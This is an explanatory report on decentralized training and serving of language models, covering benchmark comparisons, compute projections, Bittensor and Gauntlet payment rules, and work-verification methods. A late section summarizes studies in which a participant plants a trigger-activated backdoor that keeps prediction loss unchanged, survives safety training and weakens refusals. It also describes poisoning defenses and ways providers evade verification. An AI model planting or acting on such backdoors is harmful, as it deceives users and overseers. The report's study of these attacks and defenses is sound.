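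Lidin and colleagues compared the model with earlier decentralized ones and with two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centers: Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and K2, from the open research project LLM360. The scores are percentages of correct answers. MMLU covers school and professional subjects, and ARC-Challenge covers science. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a passage, and WinoGrande tests whether it can tell what an ambiguous word refers to. Guessing would score about 25% on the first three and 50% on WinoGrande.

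| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B is clearly the best of the three decentralized models. More compute does not guarantee a better model. The version of Consilience that Lidin and colleagues tested had used nearly five times the compute of INTELLECT-1, yet it scored lower on all seven of their tests and no better than chance on MMLU. They describe the Consilience project as still under way, so a later version may be better.

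Results against the data-center models are more even. Covenant-72B beat LLaMA-2-70B on two of the seven tests and K2 on three. It trailed both models on MMLU until about the last 1% of training, when the team switched from ordinary web text to a selected mixture with instructions, code and mathematics. The switch raised its score from 62.5 to 67.1, so its MMLU lead is better evidence of the value of the final data than of the network. Results for the chat versions are also mixed. Covenant's solved 26.3% of a set of competition mathematics problems, against 19.1% for K2's, but scored 63.9% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, against 79.0% for K2's.

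All of these comparisons are with old models. Meta released LLaMA-2 in July 2023, 32 months before Covenant-72B appeared. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year, the estimate Scher and colleagues used for their treaty, a developer in March 2026 could have matched LLaMA-2-70B with about 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of what Covenant-72B took. This rough calculation suggests that Covenant-72B is much stronger evidence that an open network can finish a large training run than that it can do so efficiently.

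INTELLECT-1 seems somewhat more efficient. Epoch AI rates it as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from about the same time that used similar compute. Decentralized training seems to have lost little capability relative to the compute used, although INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and the Qwen model has only 1.5 billion.

### Training on gaming cards

Pluralis-8B used half as much compute as INTELLECT-1, but it is closer to the popular idea of decentralized training. Pluralis excluded nearly all data-center chips. More than half of the outside machines had an RTX 4090 or 5090, Nvidia's top gaming cards, and most of the rest had professional graphics cards. Each machine held a few layers of the model.

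Even so, few home computers could have joined. A machine needed a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of system memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. The median machine that joined had 504 gigabytes of system memory, many times what a gaming computer usually has, and downloaded at 703 megabits per second. Many contributors were probably running rented or professional servers with consumer graphics cards.

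Machines joined the network 669 times and left 607 times over the 40 days. When a large group left at once, around step 40,000, the model's error rose briefly and then fell back. Avraham and colleagues calculate that the network processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its chips could in theory perform, 63% of the rate for a cluster of H100s on a similar model.

Pluralis judged Pluralis-8B by its training loss, because it set out to test the system rather than build a leading model. The loss ended at 2.41 and stayed slightly above that of a reference run on a dedicated cluster. Because the reference used the same compressed design, the comparison isolates the effect of unreliable machines and leaves out any quality lost to compression. It also covers only the first 27,000 of 60,000 steps. Pluralis stopped training at 500 billion tokens, though it had set its learning-rate schedule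 for 154,900 steps, or about 1.3 trillion tokens.

Outside contributors supplied only part of the network's computing power. The first and last stages of the model ran only on Pluralis's machines, which supplied 30% of the network's total rated speed. Pluralis also kept four machines in each of the five middle stages. If those were the same kind as the machines in the first and last stages, the company provided more than half of the total. All the machines together had the rated speed of about 40 H100s.

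Pluralis chose the limit of about 60 outside machines, partly because copies of a stage drift apart as their number grows. For the same reason, it added no extra machines even to its slowest stage. Over the run, 612 separate clients tried to join and 404 of them never got in, mostly because there was no room. A network may therefore have to reject hardware before it runs out of volunteers.

### The same methods inside one company

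Companies that own all their machines can spread much larger runs over long distances. Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B, nearly five times the size of Covenant-72B, in a single data center with 3,072 GPUs and then across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart. Nvidia split the data passing between the sites into chunks and sent them while the GPUs kept computing.

Much larger decentralized training runs are conceivable. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers a company that draws 10 gigawatts from many power plants and links the sites. The linked sites would run about 3.7 million GPUs and could complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. That is 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4 and about 100,000 times that used to train Covenant-72B.

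Developers can also train models in the open without a decentralized network. In August 2026 the Marin project, which began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion parameters and published its code, data and training curves as it went. According to Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), the plan called for 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP over about three months on a single cluster of 792 GPUs, made up of eleven Nvidia systems with 72 each. That would be nearly six times the total for Covenant-72B, the largest run in the table, in about the same time.

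### When could networks catch up?

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest runs overall. Decentralized runs had been growing about 20 times a year and frontier runs about 5 times, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. If both trends held, the time t to close it would follow from

(20 / 5)^t = 1,000
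t = ln 1,000 / ln 4 ≈ 5.0 years

Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which would fit a gap of about 2,000-fold. The difference hardly matters next to the uncertainty in the growth rates. Epoch AI derives the factor of 20 from a 600,000-fold increase since 2020, but over five full years that increase averages only 14-fold a year.

The runs of 2026 make the trend look even weaker. Compute for leading runs rose eightfold between INTELLECT-1, whose technical report is dated December 2024, and Covenant-72B, which appeared in March 2026. This is about 5.3 times a year, barely faster than growth at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, and a single large project could restore the old one. But growth of 20 times a year from Consilience's 2.9 × 10^23 in 2025 would require a run of about 6 × 10^24 in 2026, twelve times the size of Covenant-72B.

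| Assumptions | Gap | Yearly growth, networks against frontier | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's inputs, from December 2025 | 1,000 | 20 against 5 | 5.0 |
| The 600,000-fold rise spread over five years | 1,000 | 14 against 5 | 6.6 |
| Networks need six times the compute for equal quality | 6,000 | 20 against 5 | 6.3 |
| Covenant-72B against a frontier that grew fivefold in 2026 | 5,200 | 20 against 5 | 6.2, from December 2026 |
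| Growth from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B | 1,000 | 5.3 against 5 | More than a century |

The third row uses Epoch AI's extrapolation for a network of 10,000 nodes. The fourth is based on a frontier training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2025, about the size of Grok 4's, and on the assumption that the frontier kept growing at its earlier pace.

The legal thresholds are fixed amounts of computation, so a decentralized network can reach them without catching up with the frontier. If the computation used in the largest decentralized run grows 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's level, it would pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in spring 2027 and the California and New York threshold of 10^26 FLOP around the end of that year. With fivefold annual growth, it would pass them in early 2028 and mid-2029. These projections cover only the amount of computation, and by then 10^25 FLOP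 will be a smaller share of what the leading companies use.

### Whether bandwidth or hardware sets the limit

Slow connections are unlikely to stop this growth soon. Epoch AI calculated how much larger a model INTELLECT-1's connections could have supported. That run exchanged data once every 100 steps and rounded each value to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits would halve the traffic, and sending only a quarter of the values would reduce it to an eighth of the original, so the same connections could support a model eight times as large. A larger model also needs proportionally more data, so the training compute could be 8 × 8 = 64 times as great. Exchanging data while the chips compute might allow the model to double in size again, which would quadruple the compute.

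Together these steps would bring a run like INTELLECT-1 to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a little above the European threshold. Covenant-72B has confirmed part of this projection. It was about seven times the size of INTELLECT-1 and spent less of its time on communication, but it trained on almost the same amount of text, so it used only eight times as much compute. Epoch AI concludes that training at frontier scale is technically feasible over the internet, but its worked example reaches only about one-thirtieth of Grok 4's training compute. Closing that gap would require faster links or methods that nobody has yet combined at this scale.

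Avraham and colleagues are more optimistic about networks that split the model between machines, where the square-cube law favors larger models. They calculate that doubling both width and depth multiplies the computation for each token by about eight but the data sent between stages only by two. They note that some problems remain. If graphics cards are too small to hold bigger stages, the model needs more stages, and each token has to pass through more of them. New machines also have more to download before they can start, and the number of copies of each stage remains limited.

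Hardware is the harder constraint. At Covenant-72B's speed, 100 days of training amount to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in that time would take about 270 peers of the same kind, with about 2,200 B200s in total, and reaching 10^26 would take ten times as many. With the mix of machines used to train Pluralis-8B, reaching 10^25 would take more than 13,000 machines. Covenant AI and Pluralis attracted dozens to hundreds of contributors.

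Decentralized networks could in principle draw on far more chips than the largest data centers hold. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips worldwide at the end of 2025, when the largest data centers held around 300,000, or less than 2%. But the total includes Google's and Amazon's own chips, and a network can use only what owners choose to lend or rent to it. Epoch AI therefore looked at how much computing power earlier networks had gathered.

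A lower reference point for how far decentralized training could grow is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move. During the Covid-19 pandemic it reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, 100 days would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, comparable to the compute used to train GPT-4. This estimate could be several times too high or too low. The peak was brief, and Alexander Long of Pluralis puts it at half the size. Protein simulations are also easier to distribute than AI training, because each volunteer can work on a piece alone. Training over the internet wastes capacity, and the chips behind Pluralis-8B delivered only 24% of their rated speed. On the other hand, graphics cards are faster at the low-precision arithmetic used in AI training than at the arithmetic used in simulations.

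Bitcoin is the upper reference point for how much people have invested in hardware for a network that no company owns, when the rewards were high enough. Its miners run specialized computers in return for payment in the currency. Epoch AI values their equipment at about $30 billion, which is enough money to build an AI site of about a gigawatt and train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The comparison is only between budgets, because mining machines cannot train neural networks.

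From these two cases, Epoch AI infers that networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times in capacity and, with longer runs, train models on 50 to 5,000 times more compute. Its claim that the present growth could last three to six years does not follow from these numbers, because at 20 times a year, compute would grow 50-fold in 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in 2.8. Closing a 1,000-fold gap in five years would require decentralized runs to grow more than three-million-fold, far above even the Bitcoin ceiling, because frontier runs are growing too. This correction strengthens Epoch AI's main conclusion that networks will not reach the frontier this decade.

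Epoch AI also overstates the speed of Covenant AI's network, which it puts at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data center. At that speed, training Covenant-72B would have taken only six days. The batch sizes imply a speed of about 7 × 10^16 operations per second, roughly 4,000 times less than a frontier data center. This lower speed also fits better with Epoch AI's own estimate that the network would have to grow about 30 times to reach Folding@home's peak.

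### The case that networks will overtake data centers

Developers of decentralized networks expect much more. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, argues that a network could eventually gather far more computing power than any company and so train the best models. Networks save on cooling and can use small sources of cheap power, such as landfill gas, but they also use less efficient chips. Long considers cost secondary to model quality, because users switch easily to the best model and its developer can therefore recover even a very high training cost.

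Long concedes that volunteers will not be enough, since Folding@home's peak was about a hundredth of the computing power that Meta planned to buy in 2024, but expects payment to attract enough. Bitcoin mining drew an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, while Meta's 350,000 planned H100s would draw 0.24 gigawatts. *GPT@home*, an essay from Gensyn, another startup in the field, adds the example of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose miners ran several million GPUs at the peak and used about 70 terawatt-hours a year, or 8 gigawatts. Ethereum is a closer parallel because GPUs can run neural networks and Bitcoin mining chips cannot, though many miners used cards with much less memory than the 24 gigabytes that Pluralis-8B required.

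Long and Epoch AI both use the Bitcoin network to estimate how large a decentralized network could grow, but Long arrives at 17 gigawatts and Epoch AI at a single large AI site. The estimates differ because AI hardware costs far more per gigawatt than mining equipment. By the industry figures that Epoch AI cites, $30 billion of mining equipment draws about 14 gigawatts, or around $2 billion per gigawatt, while AI computing costs about $30 billion per gigawatt. Power is therefore a misleading measure of what a network could buy. It would be a fair measure only if most of the hardware already existed and stood idle.

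Long's comparison, which made Bitcoin about 70 times larger than Meta's 0.24 gigawatts, is also dated, because companies are now building single sites of a gigawatt and linking them. Gensyn itself expects frontier runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, more than sixty times Epoch AI's Bitcoin ceiling.

Large companies can also adopt every method that makes decentralized networks possible, and Google invented several of them, including DiLoCo. A company that uses these methods across its own sites has fast private links and machines it can trust, while a network has to check the work of strangers and replace those who leave. Better methods for slow links therefore do not by themselves narrow the gap between networks and companies. A network gains on the companies only where it can use hardware that they cannot buy or rent, such as privately owned graphics cards, or where people contribute for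 reasons other than profit.

Long's argument about quality is also a problem for networks that trail, because if users mostly choose the best model, a network that produces the twentieth best will earn little to pay its contributors. Long answers that smaller models still have value, such as image generators for a particular field or versions of open models without political censorship, and that a network could grow on these until it can train something larger. Epoch AI expects a more modest role, with networks helping to produce larger open models that follow the frontier at some distance. Both paths depend on whether enough people with suitable chips find it worthwhile to join.

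## How do networks pay strangers and check their work?

A network that pays for computing power also attracts people who want the payment without supplying the power. An anonymous peer has no reputation to lose. It may train on less data than it should, upload a copy of another peer's update, or register many times and send the same update under every name. It may also do real work to damage the model or plant hidden behavior in it. Having someone else repeat every calculation would double the compute needed for a method that already wastes it, so networks use tests that require less compute but prove less.

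### How Bittensor pays for work

Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays for many kinds of computing work. A blockchain is a ledger of accounts and payments that many computers keep and update under common rules. According to Bittensor's *The network*, the system consists of "subnets", each a separate market for one kind of work, such as running models, storing files or making predictions. A subnet's owner defines the task, "miners" do the work, and validators score the miners. The work takes place on ordinary computers outside the blockchain, which records who takes part, how validators score them and what they earn.

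The payments come from newly created tokens. According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, the chain adds a block of records every 12 seconds and creates 0.5 TAO, its currency, with each one, or 3,600 TAO a day. The rate last halved in December 2025 and will keep halving as the total approaches a cap of 21 million.

Each subnet also has its own token, called alpha, which people can trade for TAO in an automated pool. A subnet's share of the new TAO depends mainly on the average price of its alpha over time. The chain reduces the share of subnets that withhold miners' pay, and then multiplies each share s by

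1 / (1 + (θ / s)³)

where θ is normally the 32nd-largest share. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Before rescaling, a subnet whose share equals θ keeps half of it, a subnet with twice that share keeps 89%, and one with half that share keeps only 11%. Taostats' *Tao Emission* dates this rule to July 27, 2026. From November 2025 to June 2026, according to Bittensor's *Emission*, the shares depended on how much TAO people moved into and out of each subnet. Under all of these rules, investors largely decide how much a subnet receives, and the chain does not measure how useful its work is.

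The chain adds the new TAO to the subnet's pool or uses it to buy alpha there, rather than giving it to miners directly. Participants earn newly created alpha, which they can exchange for TAO. A subnet that creates one alpha per block for its participants pays out 360 alpha about every 72 minutes. By default, the owner gets 18% (64.8 alpha), the miners get 41% (147.6), and the validators and their backers get the other 41%. The owner can change the split, but the miners' share cannot fall below 33%.

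Validators decide how the miners' part is divided, and their votes count in proportion to their stake, meaning the tokens that they or their backers have committed:

stake weight = alpha staked on the subnet + 0.18 × TAO staked in a common "root" pool

By default, only the 128 accounts with the highest stake weight on a subnet can score its miners. Someone who opens a hundred accounts therefore gains no voting power without buying more tokens.

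A procedure called Yuma Consensus combines the votes. For each miner, it finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake support, and lowers any score above that level. The scores in this table come from an example in Bittensor's documentation:

| | Miner 1 | Miner 2 | Miner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from validator with 40% of stake | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Score from validator with 35% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
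| Score from validator with 25% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Highest score with majority support | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share of miners' pay without the limit | 33.5% | 34.5% | 32.0% |
| Share of miners' pay with the limit | 26.1% | 41.0% | 32.8% |

The largest validator gave miner 1 a score of 0.60, but the other two gave it 0.20 or less, so the chain counts only 0.20. The validator earns nothing for the excess. Validators earn more when they support good miners before the others agree.

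Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* compares validators only with one another. It assumes that honest validators hold most of the stake, and its guarantee weakens when they disagree among themselves. In its simulations, honest participants with 60% of the stake could keep that share against a coordinated minority by producing 60% of the useful work if their scores were uniform, but they had to produce 73% if their scores varied by 40% around the average. *PoGO* (2025), which proposes a rival design, warns that colluding participants can inflate one another's scores. A subnet therefore needs a test on which honest validators, working independently, reach similar scores.

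### Gauntlet: paying for useful updates

For model training, that test is Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced and Covenant AI later used for Covenant-72B. A validator does not check how a peer produced its pseudo-gradient. It measures whether the pseudo-gradient improves the model:

loss score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

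Here θ stands for the shared weights, Δ for the peer's pseudo-gradient, and L for the loss on D, a random sample of training text. The factor β makes the test step smaller than a real training step, because a single peer's update is noisier than the average of many. A positive score means the model predicts better with the update than without it. The test takes little compute because the validator only runs the model on a small sample, while each peer has trained on far more text.

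Loss scores vary widely between rounds, even for a peer that works the same way each time, and a validator has time to test only a few peers per round. The order of the peers within a round is more stable. The validator therefore ranks the peers it has tested and uses OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games, to update a lasting rating for each.

A copied update gets the same loss score as the original. To catch copying, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own training data in every round, and the validator calculates the loss score on both the assigned data and random data. A peer that trained on its assigned text should improve the model's predictions of that text more. The validator keeps a running average of the results:

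μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(score on assigned data − score on random data)

The sign is +1 or −1, and γ sets how slowly the average changes. An honest peer's μ rises toward 1, while a copier's stays near 0 because the copied update was trained on someone else's data and helps about equally on both samples. In Covenant-72B, the assigned portions could overlap, which would make copying from a peer with similar data harder to detect.

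A peer's final score is its rating times μ. To set the payments, the validator subtracts the lowest final score from all of them, squares the results and pays each peer in proportion. In this example with invented numbers, peer A trains on twice the usual amount of data, peer B trains on the usual amount, and peer C copies A:

| | Peer A | Peer B | Peer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss score on random data, one round | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
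| Loss score on assigned data, same round | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Rating after many rounds | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| μ after many rounds | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Final score | 24 | 16 | 0 |
| Final score squared | 576 | 256 | 0 |
| Share of pay | 69% | 31% | 0% |

A and B did better on their assigned data in nine rounds out of ten, which gives a μ of about 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. C has the same rating as A but earns nothing. Squaring raises A's share from 60% to 69%. It is meant to make one strong peer more profitable than several weak ones, so that someone with ten GPUs has a reason to combine them instead of registering ten times.

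Now suppose C stops copying and sends a harmful update with very large values. The three updates have sizes, or norms, of 1.0, 1.2 and 50, so C's would dominate a plain average. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues scaled updates relative to the median norm, which is 1.2 here. If C's update is scaled down to that size, it has about a third of the total influence in this example, and would have about a twentieth in a Covenant-72B round with the full 20 contributors. The scaling limits what one peer can do in one round, but a group of peers could still push the model in the same direction for many rounds.

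Gauntlet also runs quick checks on more peers than the loss test covers. A peer fails if its update is late or malformed, or if its copy of the model is more than about three updates away from the validator's. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five in a row cut it by about three-quarters.

In 2025, Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds in an experiment that anyone could join without approval. The model scored about as well as one trained conventionally for the same number of steps, and it learned faster in the first half of the run, probably because peers were paid more for processing more data than the standard script required. The team could not measure how much data each peer processed and estimated the total at between 100 and 200 billion tokens, so anyone reporting the model's training compute to a regulator would have been uncertain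 by a factor of two.

The validators tested five peers in each round, while 15 updates went into the model, so on average at least two-thirds of the updates entered without a loss test in that round. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a peer could do damage with a single bad update before its rating fell, or could escape detection. They also simplified the design in a way that concentrated power. Many validators could influence the payments, but the one with the most stake determined what went into the model, because it supplied the list of accepted peers and the reference copies of the model.

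### Checking that a machine did the specified work

Gauntlet rewards useful results and lets peers choose their own methods. Other systems check whether a machine performed a particular computation. These checks can also be used for inference, where a provider may charge a customer for a large model but secretly use a smaller one.

*Disputes.* *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Gensyn in which a client gives the same job to two or more trainers and investigates only if their results differ. Suppose the job has 10,000 training steps. Each trainer saves the state of the model every 100 steps and sends the referee a hash of each saved state, a short code that changes if any number in the state changes. The two trainers' codes match at step 4,200 and differ at step 4,300. The trainers rerun those 100 steps and send a code for each one, which shows that they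 first disagreed at step 4,237. The referee then compares their codes for the individual operations within that step until it finds one, such as a matrix multiplication, for which both trainers had the same inputs but reported different outputs. The referee runs only this operation itself to find out which trainer was wrong.

The trainers rerun only about 1% of the job, and the referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. One honest trainer guarantees the correct result, however many others are dishonest. If every trainer reports the same false result, no dispute arises and the client accepts it.

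The method works only if honest trainers get exactly the same numbers, and different chips often don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With rounding to whole numbers, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that makes every chip add in the same order. It increased the training time of a 1-billion-parameter model by 67% on an A100 and by 374% on the smaller T4. With two trainers on A100s, a verified run would therefore take about 2 × 1.67 = 3.3 times as much chip time as an unverified one. The version they tested ran on one GPU at a time with 32-bit numbers, whereas large training runs use many GPUs and mostly lower precision. Exact repetition has since become easier for inference. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) notes that SGLang, a program for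 running language models, has adopted code that makes outputs repeatable bit for bit.

*TOPLOC* (2025), by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues at Prime Intellect and Together AI, describes a check that doesn't require two machines to produce identical numbers. Every 32 tokens, the machine generating the text records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, since rounding affects large values least, and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint. A validator with the same model then processes the finished text in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token, and checks whether its own values are close enough to those in the fingerprint.

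The system rejects a fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 values differ noticeably in magnitude. Honest machines with different chips and software had at most 28 mismatches. When the researchers secretly added an instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 values differed, and when they used a different model, at least 125 did.

Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can still cheat by having a small model write the text and then running the large model over it once to produce a genuine fingerprint. They also expect slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect than a different model. This matters for safety because a small change in the weights may weaken a model's refusals.

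*Random re-execution.* An auditor can also rerun a sample of a provider's requests and compare the resulting words with the provider's. Models usually choose each word partly at random, but an auditor who knows the random numbers the provider used can predict the choices almost perfectly. *DiFR* (2025) reports that, with 300 tokens of output, this method detects almost perfectly when a model has been secretly reduced to 4-bit precision. The method should also detect text written by a smaller model. Sampling works best against frequent cheating. If a provider cheats on 1% of requests and every check is reliable, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If it cheats on one request in a million, the chance is 0.03%.

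Customers without access to the weights can compare a provider's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) does this with at most a few hundred tokens per audit. But a provider that recognizes the test questions can send only those to the genuine model.

Random checks of training are less secure. Arun and colleagues describe "proof-of-learning", in which a verifier repeats the parts of a run where the weights changed most. They note that other researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks on it.

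*Trusted hardware.* Some processors, including Nvidia's H100, can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, using a secret key built into the chip. This removes the need to repeat the work to check it, but relies on trust in the manufacturer and the chip's defenses. The assurance is weaker when the contributor owns the machine and can physically tamper with it. Most gaming cards lack the feature, so requiring it would exclude much of the hardware that open networks are meant to attract.

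*Cryptographic proofs.* A machine can instead produce a mathematical proof that it ran a program correctly, which a verifier can check without trusting the machine or rerunning the program. The proof can also keep the weights secret. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program itself. Ong and colleagues calculate that with zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 23 days to prove and 18 days to check. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof into layers so that an auditor could check only some of them, but a provider that knew which layers the auditor would check could cheat in the others.

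| Method | What a passed check shows | Published cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verde | The result is exactly what the job specified, if at least one trainer is honest | At least 2 times the original work; about 3.3 times for a 1-billion-parameter model on A100s | Trainers that agree on the same false result |
| TOPLOC | The provider ran the stated model over the text | 0.26 milliseconds per token for the provider and 81 milliseconds to validate, for a 13-billion-parameter model | Text from a smaller model, slight fine-tuning, some use of 8-bit precision |
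| Random re-execution (*DiFR*) | The sampled outputs match the stated model and settings | None for the provider; the auditor reruns the sample | Rare cheating |
| Trusted hardware | A genuine chip loaded the stated software | Varies with the chip and the task | Physical tampering, faults in the software or data |
| Cryptographic proof (zkLLM) | The computation was correct, with no need to trust the machine | 986 seconds per token to prove and 803 to check, for a 13-billion-parameter model | Faults in the specified program or data |

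### Correct work can still produce an unsafe model

None of these methods tests how the finished model will behave. Some attacks are easy to notice because they disrupt training. *SENTINEL* (2026) addresses these attacks in networks that split the model between peers, where one peer's corrupted output spreads to every later stage. It checks each stage, and its F1 scores, which reflect both missed attacks and false alarms, exceed 90%. A backdoor is harder to notice because its hidden behavior appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger.

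*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a participant holding only part of a model could plant a backdoor in it. The researchers divided a 1-billion-parameter model into four parts and let an attacker control one of the middle parts while the group fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance. The model's error on held-out text barely changed, but with the trigger present, the share of dangerous requests it handled safely fell from 80% to 6%. After additional safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of dangerous requests.

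The model was small, the network used no defenses, and the attacker knew the starting model and which layers it held. Attackers in an open network would often know the starting model, since contributors need its weights. The experiment does not show that the same attack would succeed against Gauntlet, where peers submit updates to the whole model. But Gauntlet's main test also measures prediction error, and this experiment shows that prediction error can stay almost the same while a model becomes dangerous. Covenant-72B's benchmark scores do not rule out a backdoor either, because they cover knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, which a backdoor could leave intact.

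Repeating the training exactly would have exposed this attacker, who changed the weights in ways the job did not specify. Verde could therefore protect against a dishonest trainer, at two or more times the cost. It could not help if the training data were already poisoned, because every honest trainer would reproduce the same backdoor and there would be no dispute.

An attacker may need to poison very little data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which an attack succeeded almost every time with less than 1% of the fine-tuning data poisoned. Its own experiments indicate that later alignment training deactivates backdoors from poisoned data but does not remove them. A coordinating team that fine-tunes the finished model itself, as Covenant AI did, therefore cannot count on this step to remove a backdoor planted by an earlier contributor.

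*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) also tests a defense that looks for backdoors directly. In the study, organizations improve a model together without sharing their data. Each trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and exchanges it with its neighbors. One poisoned participant gave its neighbors a backdoor that made their models refuse any prompt containing a trigger, although those models had never seen a poisoned example. The attack worked 48–63% of the time on average. With the defense, CHORUS, each participant tests its neighbors' adapters and rejects suspicious ones before combining them. This cut the attack's success rate to at most 2.2% and added almost no communication. In open pretraining, validators would have to screen updates to the whole model every round, but in Gauntlet's 2025 run they had time to test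 the loss of only five peers per round.

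## How does a network run a model that no single company hosts?

Running a finished model is easier for a network than training one, because the machines have no updates to exchange and a dishonest participant can spoil only the answers that pass through its machine. Networks run models in two ways. In a marketplace, each participant holds a whole model on one server or a tightly linked group of servers, and a router sends each request to a participant with spare capacity. In a chain, each machine holds only some of the model's layers, and every token of an answer passes through all the machines in turn. A chain can therefore use much smaller machines, but it answers more slowly.

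### A token's path through a chain

The chain design began with Petals, which its developers introduced in *Petals* (2022) so that volunteers could pool their graphics cards. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, used it to run BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters that takes up more than 350 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Petals produces each token in four steps:

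1. The user's computer, called the client, looks up the latest token in a table that gives every token a list of numbers, its embedding. The client stores this table itself, since it makes up less than 3% of BLOOM's weights.
2. The client sends the embedding to the first server, which applies its layers. These layers also need information about the earlier words, which the server saved when those words passed through.
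3. The server sends the result, the activations, to the next server and a copy to the client. The other servers do the same until the token has passed through every layer.
4. The client turns the final activations into a probability for each possible next token, picks one and starts again with it.

The client uses a shortest-path search to choose the fastest chain of servers that covers all the layers, based on the compute speeds that servers publish and the delay it measures to each of them. A new server takes the consecutive layers where the network has the least capacity, and servers later switch layers if doing so would raise total capacity by at least 20%.

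When a server disconnects in the middle of an answer, the information it had saved is lost. The client keeps copies of everything it sent to that stage, so it can send them to a replacement server, which rebuilds the lost information. Borzunov and colleagues tested this on a smaller model with 1,024 tokens of text and one failure in every thousand transfers. Petals processed 7.8 tokens per second, compared with 0.5 for a simpler system that started over after each failure. With no failures, the simpler system was faster, at 15.5 tokens per second compared with 10.7 for Petals.

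The open-source program Mesh LLM combines both designs. McKelvey (2026) explains in *Mesh LLM* that a machine can answer a request itself, pass it to another machine that has the model loaded, or split a model across several machines if it is too big for one. The machines find each other by exchanging announcements, without a central server, though the project runs two relays for machines that cannot connect directly. According to Mesh LLM's documentation, a user can join the public mesh with one command and does not have to contribute a graphics card. If a model that people are requesting loses its last server, idle machines detect this within about 60 seconds and can load the model.

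When Mesh LLM splits a model across machines, each machine downloads only its own part, as a speaker from the project explains in Conffab's *What If You Never Needed an API Key Again?* Mesh LLM assigns layers in proportion to each machine's memory and excludes any machine with a round-trip delay above 80 milliseconds.

### Why delay limits a single reply

The activations for one token are small. Mesh LLM has packaged GLM-5.1, a large Chinese open model, for use in chains. Its *GLM 5.1 UD Q3 K S layers* lists 79 layers, 337 gigabytes of compressed weights and activations of 6,144 values. At 16 bits per value, one token's activations come to about 98,000 bits, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can send in one millisecond.

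Suppose four machines with 96 gigabytes of memory each hold this model, and the user sits at the first. Each token crosses four links: from the first machine to the second, third and fourth, and back to the first. If each machine computes for 15 milliseconds, an invented but plausible figure, the time per token is as follows:

| Connection | One-way delay per link | Sending, four links | Delay, four links | Computing | Total | Tokens per second |
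|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 40 ms | 4 ms | 160 ms | 60 ms | 224 ms | 4.5 |
| 1 gigabit per second | 40 ms | 0.4 ms | 160 ms | 60 ms | 220 ms | 4.5 |
| 100 megabits per second | 2 ms | 4 ms | 8 ms | 60 ms | 72 ms | 13.9 |

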